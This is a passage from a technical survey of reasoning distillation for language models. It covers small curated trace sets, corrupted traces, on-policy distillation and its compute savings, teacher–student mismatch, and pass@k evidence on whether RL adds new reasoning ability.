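Ye and colleagues also claim that a small, well-chosen set beats a large one. When they trained the same model on OpenThoughts-114k, an open collection of 114,000 examples with solutions by R1, it averaged 58.3% over ten tests. The student trained on 817 examples averaged 72.8%. They suspect the larger collection's problems were too unfocused.

The OpenThoughts student's deficit may also come partly from how its answers were marked. It trailed by an average of 6.6 points on the three small tests, where Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, and by 18 points on the other seven, where they took a single answer, always choosing the most probable next token. It did worst on primary-school mathematics, scoring 39.0%, although the untrained model had scored 56.7%. Always choosing the most probable token can make a model get stuck repeating itself. When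 Ye and colleagues saw repetition at the end of some of LIMO's long outputs, they extracted the most likely final answer from the text, but they describe doing this only for LIMO. If the OpenThoughts student also got stuck and its answers weren't extracted this way, the marking accounts for part of its deficit.

Other results show that more examples do help. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) reports AIME 2024 scores for students of two sizes trained on R1 traces that the company Bespoke Labs had collected and cleaned. The last column adds DeepSeek's own students, which started from different Qwen models.

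| Student | Before training | 1,000 traces | 17,000 traces | 800,000 examples (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 26.7 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 72.6 |
| 7B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 55.5 |

For a 32B student model, the first thousand traces bring the largest gain per example, but the score keeps rising with more data. On MATH-500 this further rise is much smaller, from 92.6% with 1,000 traces to 94.3% with 800,000 examples.

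Muennighoff and colleagues found almost no benefit from more data. Training on all 59,029 of their examples gave 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the thousand they selected, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. With only 30 problems, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a large gain. There was also little room for improvement, because a student close to its teacher's level has less to gain from more of the teacher's traces. The teacher, Gemini Flash Thinking, scored 60.0% on the same problems, while R1 scored 79.8%.

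### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

The s1 group graded its 1,000 traces and found that only 53.6% reach the correct answer. It kept the wrong ones because it wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and the student still improved by 23 points on AIME. This suggests that students don't learn mainly the mathematical content of the traces, because so many errors should then have done obvious harm.

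In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and colleagues tested what a student learns from reasoning traces by damaging them. They corrupted the content with wrong answers or altered numbers, and broke up the structure by shuffling or deleting steps. Yu and colleagues report that breaking up the structure reduced the student's performance more than corrupting the content did. They also cite an extreme case in which Yang and colleagues substantially improved a model's reasoning with only ten examples, all with corrupted content.

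This is plausible given how SFT works. Suppose a trace reads, "7 × 8 is 54, and 6 more makes 60. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so the total is 62." Changing the 56 to 57 puts a false statement into the training data, but the student saw the correct product many times in pre-training and is unlikely to forget it. It still learns to recheck a product and use the corrected value in later steps. If the two sentences are swapped, "Wait" comes before there is anything to correct. The student then learns to predict words of doubt where they serve no purpose, and the trace no longer shows an error followed by its correction.

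This argument holds only if the student already learned arithmetic in pre-training. Corrupted traces probably couldn't teach a subject that was missing from pre-training, and the experiments with them don't suggest otherwise. Even in familiar subjects, the quality of the steps matters. Do and colleagues trained better students by choosing traces whose intermediate steps were relevant and followed from one another. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality, and students trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than students trained on the worst. But students trained on better solutions also wrote longer answers, so length may explain part of the gap.

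### What changed in the student

Hu and colleagues found that on AIME problems, their R1-distilled student used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as R1 did. The base model hardly used them, and typically broke a problem into numbered steps and followed them to the end.

To find out whether the student had merely picked up R1's vocabulary, they banned the words that set it apart, so that it could no longer write them at all:

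| Test | Base model | Student | Student with words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 52.9 | 38.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

(The student's AIME 2025 score in this test, 52.9%, is slightly higher than the 50.0% in the study's main results.) The ban lowered its scores by up to 15 points, but it kept between two-thirds and nine-tenths of its gain over the base model. In one solution it switched to Chinese midway and went on doubting and correcting itself in that language, so it had learned more than a list of words. The example also shows that the ban had gaps, so the test doesn't measure how well the student would do if it actually stopped revising its work.

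Hu and colleagues describe the student as having learned two habits: trying several approaches to a problem, and monitoring its own progress, which includes noticing errors and backing out of them. They had GPT-4o mark and count every instance of both in the answers. The student trained on R1's traces showed both habits more often than the base model or any of the zero-RL models, and across the models, higher counts correlated with higher scores.

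That correlation is weaker evidence than the word ban. The habits were counted per answer, and the student's answers to AIME problems were about 12 times as long as the base model's, which gave each habit more chances to appear. But length can't fully explain the difference, because on MATH-500 the zero-RL model DAPO wrote longer answers than the student and still showed the habits less often.

More exploration in a teacher's traces is not always better for the student. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which teachers that reasoned directly towards an answer sometimes produced better students than teachers that kept branching off. A student needs to learn when changing approach is worthwhile, and a trace full of detours may mainly teach it to take detours.

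### Why small students gain less

Training on the same 17,000 R1 traces raised the 32B student's AIME score by 36.6 points and the 7B student's by 10. Averaged over AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the 32B student gained 18.2 points and the 7B student gained 7.4. The 7B student gained less even though it had more room to improve.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, a 2025 paper by Yuetai Li, Xiang Yue and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this problem. Yu and colleagues list it among several studies in which weak models had trouble learning the complex patterns in long traces. Li and colleagues make the training data easier by mixing short traces with long ones or by using a smaller teacher. Ding and colleagues use a medium-sized model that learns from the strong teacher and then writes traces for the small student. Boizard and colleagues found that a 0.5B student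 trained on long mathematical traces did worse than one trained on plain answers.

One reason long traces can fail to help a small model is that each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a student makes a mistake in 1% of steps and never notices, it completes a 20-step solution without error 82% of the time, but a 200-step solution only 13% of the time. With mistakes in 0.1% of steps, it completes the 200-step solution without error 82% of the time. Long traces are supposed to compensate by teaching the student to catch its mistakes, but that also takes skill, and a weak student may learn to write "wait, let me check" and then approve the wrong result.

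Shorter traces aren't always better for weak models, however. According to Yu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. A weak model may need more steps than a strong one because it can do less in each, but it may also be more likely to make errors over a long chain of steps.

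Some apparent failures may be due to too little training. Yu and colleagues cite two studies that found several passes over the data important for reasoning SFT. DeepSeek's 7B student did far better on AIME with 800,000 examples than the other 7B student did with 17,000 traces. The different starting models account for some of that difference, but a 7B model can learn from R1 with enough examples and suitable pre-training. A thousand traces may be enough for a 32B model that only needs to change how it approaches problems, but they help much less when a model still has to learn how to carry out the steps.

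### A teacher rewarded for explaining

Cetin and colleagues, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, changed the teacher instead of the student. Ordinary RL rewards a model for solving problems, but solving a problem and explaining it well are different skills. Their teacher, a 7B Qwen model, gets the question together with its solution and only has to write the reasoning that connects them. A second 7B model plays the student, and the teacher's reward depends on how useful the explanation is to it:

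$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

The first term, r^SS, measures whether the explanation leads the student to the solution. It is the average log-probability the student assigns to the tokens of the correct solution after reading the question and the explanation, plus a weighted contribution from the least probable token. This contribution lowers the term when a single step baffles the student, even if the average is high.

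A teacher could score well on this term by stating the solution outright, which would teach the student nothing about finding it. The second term prevents this by comparing the two models' probabilities for each token of the explanation. The teacher's probabilities are computed given the question and the solution, and the student's given only the question and the explanation so far. The difference is KL(teacher‖student), again averaged over the tokens with extra weight on the worst one, and λ sets the term's weight. If the teacher writes something that makes sense only to a reader who has seen the solution, the divergence is large and the reward falls, so the teacher has to proceed in steps that the student might have taken itself.

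With this reward, the teacher can also learn from problems too hard for ordinary GRPO, because its explanations nearly always differ in how much they help.

Cetin and colleagues compared the teacher's explanations with the Bespoke Labs traces, using the same questions. These are the students' average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond:

| Student | Examples | Before training | R1 traces | 7B teacher's explanations |
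|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's students scored higher on all three tests in all four comparisons. With 17,000 examples, the lead on AIME is only one problem in 30 for either size of student, so the results with 1,000 examples are more convincing. The 7B student improved more from the small teacher's first 1,000 explanations than from 17,000 traces from R1, which is almost a hundred times the small teacher's size.

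This doesn't make the large teacher unnecessary. Before its RL training, the 7B teacher had a short round of SFT on R1's traces, using the dataset from Bespoke Labs. It also needs a correct solution to every problem, which R1 does not.

A separate test supports the reward. Before the RL stage, the group had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained 16 students, one on each rank. The students' scores followed the ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.89. The student trained on the top-ranked explanations got 90% of the improvement that R1's traces had brought, so even before RL the small teacher model could explain well if its best attempts were selected.

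The teacher's explanations also helped students on a task the teacher had never trained on, a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. A model trained on the game with RL solved 50.8% of the test puzzles. A student trained on the teacher's explanations of 16,000 Countdown puzzles did better. Another student, trained only on the teacher's mathematics and programming explanations, which included no Countdown puzzles, solved 49.2%.

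## Why is a teacher's feedback cheaper than a reward?

Distillation usually takes far less computing than RL. Hu and colleagues needed under 48 GPU-hours to train a student that beat RL models of a kind that typically takes more than 3,000. Part of the difference comes from using a teacher that someone else has already trained, and the rest comes from how much a student can learn from each piece of text.

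### One bit per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A right-or-wrong reward answers one such question per rollout, so it carries at most one bit, whether the rollout has 60 tokens or 6,000. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. On a hard problem the reward is nearly always zero, so one more zero adds very little information.

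A student can learn something from every token of a teacher's trace. Suppose the student gives three of the teacher's tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These tokens carry 0.15, 1 and 3.3 bits, about 4.5 in total, which is more than the reward for a whole rollout can carry. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that RL teaches a fixed number of bits per rollout, while distillation teaches a number that grows with the rollout's length.

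But the number of bits in a trace, which limits how much a student could learn from it, doesn't show how much of that will help with the task. If the teacher begins a step with "Hence" and the student had given that word a probability of 1%, the word carries 6.6 bits, none of them about mathematics. The reward carries only one bit, all of it about whether the answer was right. RL beat distillation in seven of the eight comparisons by Javaheri and colleagues, who had expected distillation's richer signal to win.

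### Practising on someone else's mistakes

Extra bits also can't cure exposure bias, since a student of fixed traces never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) borrows a result from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. In the worst case, the number of errors a copying student makes grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that one token in 10,000 departs from anything the teacher would write. A student that recovers at once produces an average of 0.1 bad tokens in a 1,000-token answer and 0.2 in a 2,000-token answer. If the student never recovers, every token after the first departure is bad, and doubling the length nearly quadruples the average, from about 48 bad tokens to about 187.

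Real students fall somewhere in between. R1's traces contain false starts and corrections, so a student trained on them learns something about recovering from mistakes, though from R1's mistakes rather than its own. Judging by DeepSeek's distilled models, this is often sufficient.

If the expert comments on the learner's own attempts instead, the errors grow only in proportion to their length. This result assumes that the expert's advice is good in any situation. Song and Zheng warn that a language model may be a poor judge of text very unlike its own, and later experiments support this warning.

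### On-policy distillation, step by step

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from text it generates itself, as in RL, but a teacher model scores every token instead of the student receiving a single reward. Thinking Machines Lab compares the methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing games without a coach and finding out only who won, and SFT on traces is like watching a grandmaster play from positions that a beginner never reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the learner's own moves.

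Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a rollout for a problem.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and returns the log-probability that it would have given to each token.
3. The training program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's, and uses the difference as that token's advantage.
4. The program updates the student as in RL, except that every token has its own weight.

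In symbols, the advantage of token t is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the student, and both probabilities take the problem and the rollout so far as given. Suppose the problem is 7 × 8 + 6, and the student writes "7 × 8 = 54, so 54 + 6 = 60". Four of its tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
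|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 54 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| so | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

The update makes "54" much less likely and barely changes the probabilities of the other tokens. The final answer is wrong, but it gets no penalty because it follows from what comes before. GRPO would penalise every token equally. Thinking Machines Lab shows a real case in which a small student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the misguided phrases and barely penalise the wrong answer at the end.

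The advantage averaged over the student's possible tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities, is the negative reverse KL divergence. Suppose the student gives 60% probability to "56", 30% to "54" and 10% to some other number, while the teacher gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. The advantages are then +0.49, −3.40 and −2.30, and their weighted average is −0.96. This average reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

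The teacher only reads the rollout, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, which takes much less computing time than writing them one after another. The method needs neither reference answers nor finished rollouts. It also avoids GRPO's trouble with hard problems, since eight wrong rollouts still get eight different sets of scores.

### Qwen's comparison

The figures that made the method popular come from Alibaba. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) starts with an 8B student that had already learned from a teacher's traces, and continues its training in two ways:

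| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's traces | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gained 19.4 points on AIME, while RL gained 12.6 and took ten times as long.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of denser feedback, because the distilled student also had access to a stronger model. The student in the RL run had to discover by trial and error what that model could pass on. Qwen's largest models had already been trained with RL, which raised the 235B flagship from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 in 170 steps. The 1,800 hours don't include any of the teacher's training. RL recipes also vary widely, so another run might have come closer.

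### Nine times cheaper, or thirty

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B-Base. It first fine-tuned the model on traces for 400,000 problems, which brought the model's score on AIME 2024 to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%.

To say how much this saved, the company needed the cost of reaching 70% with more traces. It didn't train that model. Its scores had been rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of problems, and it extended the line until it crossed 70%, at about 2 million. The table gives the compute from the 60% checkpoint onwards, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations:

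| From 60% to 70% | Student's compute | Teacher's compute |
|---|---|---|
| More traces (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.82 | 0.84 |

If the traces already exist, SFT uses only the student's 15 units. Dividing that by 0.82 + 0.84 gives the lower estimate, a ninefold reduction. If a teacher has to write the traces first, SFT uses 49 units and the reduction is thirtyfold.

Both estimates leave out the compute used to train the checkpoint that the two routes share. That training took 3.8 units of the student's compute and 8.5 of the teacher's, far more than the on-policy stage itself. Counted from the base model, the saving shrinks to between three and five times, which is still worthwhile. On-policy distillation needed little compute here partly because SFT had already done most of the training.

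The extrapolation could err in either direction. Thinking Machines Lab calls it optimistic for SFT, since progress might stall before 2 million problems. But better traces might require fewer problems. The company notes that an 8B student of a later version of R1 reached 86%, though the number of problems is unknown. The table's compute is for a 32B teacher, but the company used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student's base model, so the student was recovering what Qwen's training had already added to that base.

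### Copying a policy that RL has found

Another experiment in the same post is closer to a pure test of dense feedback. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the resulting model to teach the original base model. Teacher and student had the same size and starting point, so the student could not benefit from a larger model's knowledge. RL took 70 steps to reach its final level, while on-policy distillation reached it in under 10, which the company estimates as seven to ten times fewer steps. It estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, because the distillation steps could also use shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

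According to the company, RL uses most of its compute on search. It tries many variations on what the model already does and keeps the few that raise the reward. A student learning from the finished model can skip this search and learn only the final policy.

For a single student, however, this saves no compute, because someone has to run the RL before the distillation. The experiment shows that copying a policy takes much less compute than finding it through RL.

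### What the feedback is about

Several experiments suggest that the useful part of the teacher's feedback is about the teacher's way of working and has little to do with the particular problem. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the transfer with only one problem, a calculus limit, on which the student generated 5,120 rollouts. The student still came close to the teacher's AIME score, though it can't have learned much mathematics from a single exercise.

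*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) sorts the training problems by whether the teachers can solve them. A teacher that had been through additional RL improved its student even on problems the teacher always got wrong, but a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help even when it solved every problem. For any given teacher, the solved and unsolved problems worked about equally well for training.

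Dense feedback can also make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with JustRL-1.5B, a small model that RL had improved considerably, and trained it with its own pre-RL version as the teacher. Its performance fell almost exactly to its pre-RL level. A 7B teacher from the same family as the pre-RL model lowered it to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. In both cases the student learned the teacher's habits, which worked less well for it than its own.

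New facts are harder for a teacher to pass on than new skills. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) uses a set of artificial tasks to compare a teacher that has a new skill with one that has new facts. Four student models learned the skill, going from almost no correct answers to more than 95%. When the answers depended on the new facts, none of the students got more than about 30% right. They kept dividing their probability among candidates they couldn't tell apart.

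One remedy is to combine the teacher's feedback with a reward. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights the feedback by how much it improves the student's chance of success, estimated from the final rewards of ordinary rollouts. The method beat both plain distillation and RL on mathematics, programming and medical questions. But it works only where a program can check the answers, so it loses one advantage of on-policy distillation, which can be used without such checks.

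### Who pays for the teacher?

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 of those hours and generated some 5.3 million rollouts. The total doesn't include training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek had earlier reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours.

By comparison, Qwen saved 16,120 GPU-hours on one student. At that rate, if a teacher took as many GPU-hours to train as R1, the savings would exceed that total with the tenth student. This estimate is rough because the two companies may have used different GPUs and R1 wasn't Qwen's teacher. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher would do better to run RL on the small model directly. A developer who plans several sizes can train the largest with RL and distil the others. Alibaba did this with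 Qwen3, and reports that its small models needed a tenth of the GPU-hours that the full sequence of training stages would have taken.

Because R1's weights are public, everyone else pays only for the compute to run the model. But a company that wants a model better than any existing one, or a model for a task that no existing one does well, still has to pay for the search. Laboratories that train several specialists with RL and merge them into one model by on-policy distillation also have to pay for a separate RL run for each specialist.

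### The teacher's probabilities

For on-policy distillation, the training program must submit the student's rollout to the teacher and get back the probability the teacher assigns to each token. This is easy with an open model but usually impossible with one that a company offers only as a service. Song and Zheng call the first kind of access white-box and the second black-box. With black-box access, a developer can still fine-tune on the teacher's answers, or ask the teacher to grade or compare the student's attempts, but those judgements carry much less information than a score for every token.

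Where the teacher's probabilities are available, a few per position can be enough. Li and colleagues compared scoring only the token that the student wrote with scoring its 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens at each position, and the results were about the same. Scoring just the single most likely token was clearly worse.

### Instability

In the worked example above, one token had an advantage of −3.40 and the others were close to zero. Real rollouts are similar. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that on mathematics problems the most negative 1% of advantages account for 96% of the size of early updates. A few tokens to which the teacher gives a very low probability can therefore control the course of the whole training run. Within ten steps, the average probability that the student gave to the tokens of its original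 rollouts fell to about 40% of its starting value, so the student was abandoning approaches that might have worked.

The group used two much stronger teachers to train a 1.5B model that had been distilled from R1. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is from the same family as the student, scores 69.8% on AIME 2024. Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning scores 55.6%.

| Training of the 1.5B student | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
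|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 44.4 |
| RL (GRPO) | 31.8 | 47.8 |
| SFT on Skywork's traces | 33.5 | 51.5 |
| On-policy distillation from Skywork | 37.1 | 54.4 |
| On-policy distillation from Phi-4 | 13.3 | 35.1 |
| Relaxed version, from Skywork | 41.6 | 57.1 |
| Relaxed version, from Phi-4 | 32.1 | 47.0 |

Training with Phi-4 as the teacher cut the student's AIME score by more than half. The relaxed version of the method sets a lower limit on negative advantages and, later in training, concentrates on the tokens where the student is least certain. With this version, training with Phi-4 raised the student's score slightly, but Phi-4 was still a much worse teacher than the other model.

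Long rollouts also make training less stable. Li and colleagues found that training worked best when they limited rollouts to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000, it tended to break down late in the run. With the 15,000-token limit, the breakdown started at the ends of rollouts and spread towards the beginning. To find out why, they let the teacher take over from unfinished student rollouts. The teacher's success rate was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. By then the teacher was continuing text it was unlikely to have written itself. There is little reason to trust its scores that late in a rollout, which is a serious limit for a method meant to teach long reasoning.

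### Teachers with foreign habits

A higher-scoring model isn't necessarily a better teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest of four teachers was the least effective for a 1.7B base model. Li and colleagues tested two teachers of roughly equal strength on a 1.5B student distilled from R1. Training with JustRL-1.5B, a copy of that student further trained with RL, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The other teacher, a 7B model also distilled from R1, was slightly stronger but produced no improvement.

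Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher's habits must be close enough to the student's for its scores to make sense on the student's text, and that the teacher must have learned something the student's own training didn't contain. R1's 7B student met only the first condition, because it had learned from the same data as the smaller model. A simple check on habits is to measure how much the two models' lists of most likely next tokens overlap at each position. This overlap rose from 72% to more than 91% in successful runs but didn't change in failing ones.

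In October 2026, researchers at Nvidia used the same measure to question whether the student needs to keep writing new rollouts at all. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, had the student write its rollouts once, before training, and reused them throughout. This beat the fully on-policy method for 14 of 17 pairs of teacher and student, and ran up to 11.4 times faster. The scores below are averages over four mathematics competitions:

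| Student | Overlap at the start | Before training | New rollouts throughout | Rollouts written once | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

Fixed rollouts generally had the largest advantage where the overlap was low. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a student unlike its teacher writes longer and stranger text as training goes on, which the teacher scores badly. The student's original rollouts are shorter and closer to what the teacher would write.

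This weakens the argument from compounding errors without refuting it. Replacing the student's rollouts with the teacher's made the results worse, so training on the student's own text does matter. It seems to matter less whether that text comes from the current version of the student, perhaps because most of the mistakes worth training on are already present at the start of training.

It is less clear whether a student should first learn from the teacher's traces. Li and colleagues found that this made later on-policy distillation much more effective, but Zhao and colleagues found that it did harm. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Li and colleagues started from a base model, which had not yet learned to write solutions, while Zhao and colleagues started from models that already could.

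### Can a student pass its teacher?

The objective of on-policy distillation is at its best when the student and the teacher are identical, so nothing in it pushes the student any further. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, change this by adding a reference model, normally the student as it was before training. Their Generalized On-Policy Distillation aims at

$$\log \pi = \log \pi_T + (\lambda - 1)\,(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{constant}$$

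With λ = 1, the student copies the teacher. With a larger λ, its target moves past the teacher, further away from the reference model. Suppose a step has one good and one bad continuation, and the good one has a probability of 60% under the reference model and 90% under the teacher. With λ = 1.25, the student's target is about 93%.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a 4B model whose teacher was a copy of itself after RL. The teacher averaged 46.0% on four sets of competition problems, and the student reached 48.0% with λ = 1.25. Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher only to 46.9%. At λ = 1.5 training could become unstable, since exaggerating the teacher's preferences also exaggerates its quirks. A much larger 30B teacher scored 59.7%, but the 4B student it trained reached only 42.6% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.3% when the teacher's preferences were exaggerated.

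Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, let a weak teacher improve a stronger student. They compare the teacher with its own earlier version and reward the student for tokens that RL had made more likely:

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_{T,\text{before}}(y_t)}$$

Subtracting the earlier version removes what the small model was already likely to write, including many of its weaknesses, and leaves what RL changed. A penalty keeps the student from drifting too far from its starting point. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, while R1's 7B student started at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%, while the direct method raised it to 63.1%. The same pair of small models also raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%.

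This approach can save compute even when the teacher's training is counted. In a separate run, 1,500 steps of RL on a 1.5B model took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, or 5,120 GPU-hours, and transferring the result to the 7B model took another 32 GPU-hours. RL directly on the 7B model took twice as long as on the 1.5B model and gave a lower score after the same number of steps. The small models' preferences mean little on text that neither would write, which limits the method. Training on rollouts of 2,000 tokens gave better results than training on 6,000, and the best penalty strength varied between pairs of models.

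A student that outscores its teacher hasn't necessarily learned to solve new kinds of problems. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studies ordinary on-policy distillation in small models and finds that students never solved as many problems in one attempt after training as they had in many attempts before it. The gains came from problems that the student could already solve some of the time, and the share that it could solve at least once changed little in most runs. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* mentions an improvement in pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts) after distillation from larger models, so this limit may not always hold.

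## Does reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its base model could not?

RL greatly raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or became reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once.

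### Counting attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Making exactly k attempts gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which is a noisy estimate. Evaluators therefore make a larger number of attempts n, count the correct ones c, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose one attempt out of four is correct. Three of the six possible pairs do not include it, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated evaluations. It is noisiest when k equals n, because then there is only one group.

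RL can raise pass@k, averaged over several problems, for small k and lower it for large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

With a single attempt, the model does about three times as well after RL. With seven or more attempts, the base model does better, because it will eventually solve both problems.

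### Where the curves cross

*DeepSeekMath* reported this pattern in one model in 2024. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for it much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 32B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained with RL, including DAPO-32B. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, several sets of programming problems, and mathematics problems with pictures. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger sets and up to 1,024 on small, hard ones such as AIME.

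The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the strongest RL models led by almost 30 points at one attempt but lost that lead as attempts increased. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, RL reduced the number solved from 23 to 20, though one of the 20 was a problem the base model had not solved.

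From these results, Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model produce correct solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the base model's own most typical ones. That comparison covered only two AIME problems, so the lists of solved problems are better evidence.

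The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems and tested the results on 821 others. The base model solved 69.1% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts. They treated this as a ceiling for the RL models' single-attempt scores, which fell 41.0 to 45.3 points short of it, so even the best score was less than half the ceiling.

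The length of training mattered more. These are the scores on the 821 test problems, in per cent, for the model trained with GRPO:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. On MATH-500, all six algorithms slightly raised pass@256 early in training, from 96.2% to between 96.4% and 97.4%. The loss of solvable problems therefore seems to result from prolonged training on one set of problems more than from an automatic effect of RL.

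Distillation gave a different curve, with the 7B model distilled from R1 scoring clearly above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that a student can learn ways of reasoning from its teacher that RL on the base model wouldn't have found.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a limit. Suppose RL maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀:

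$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term is fixed and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

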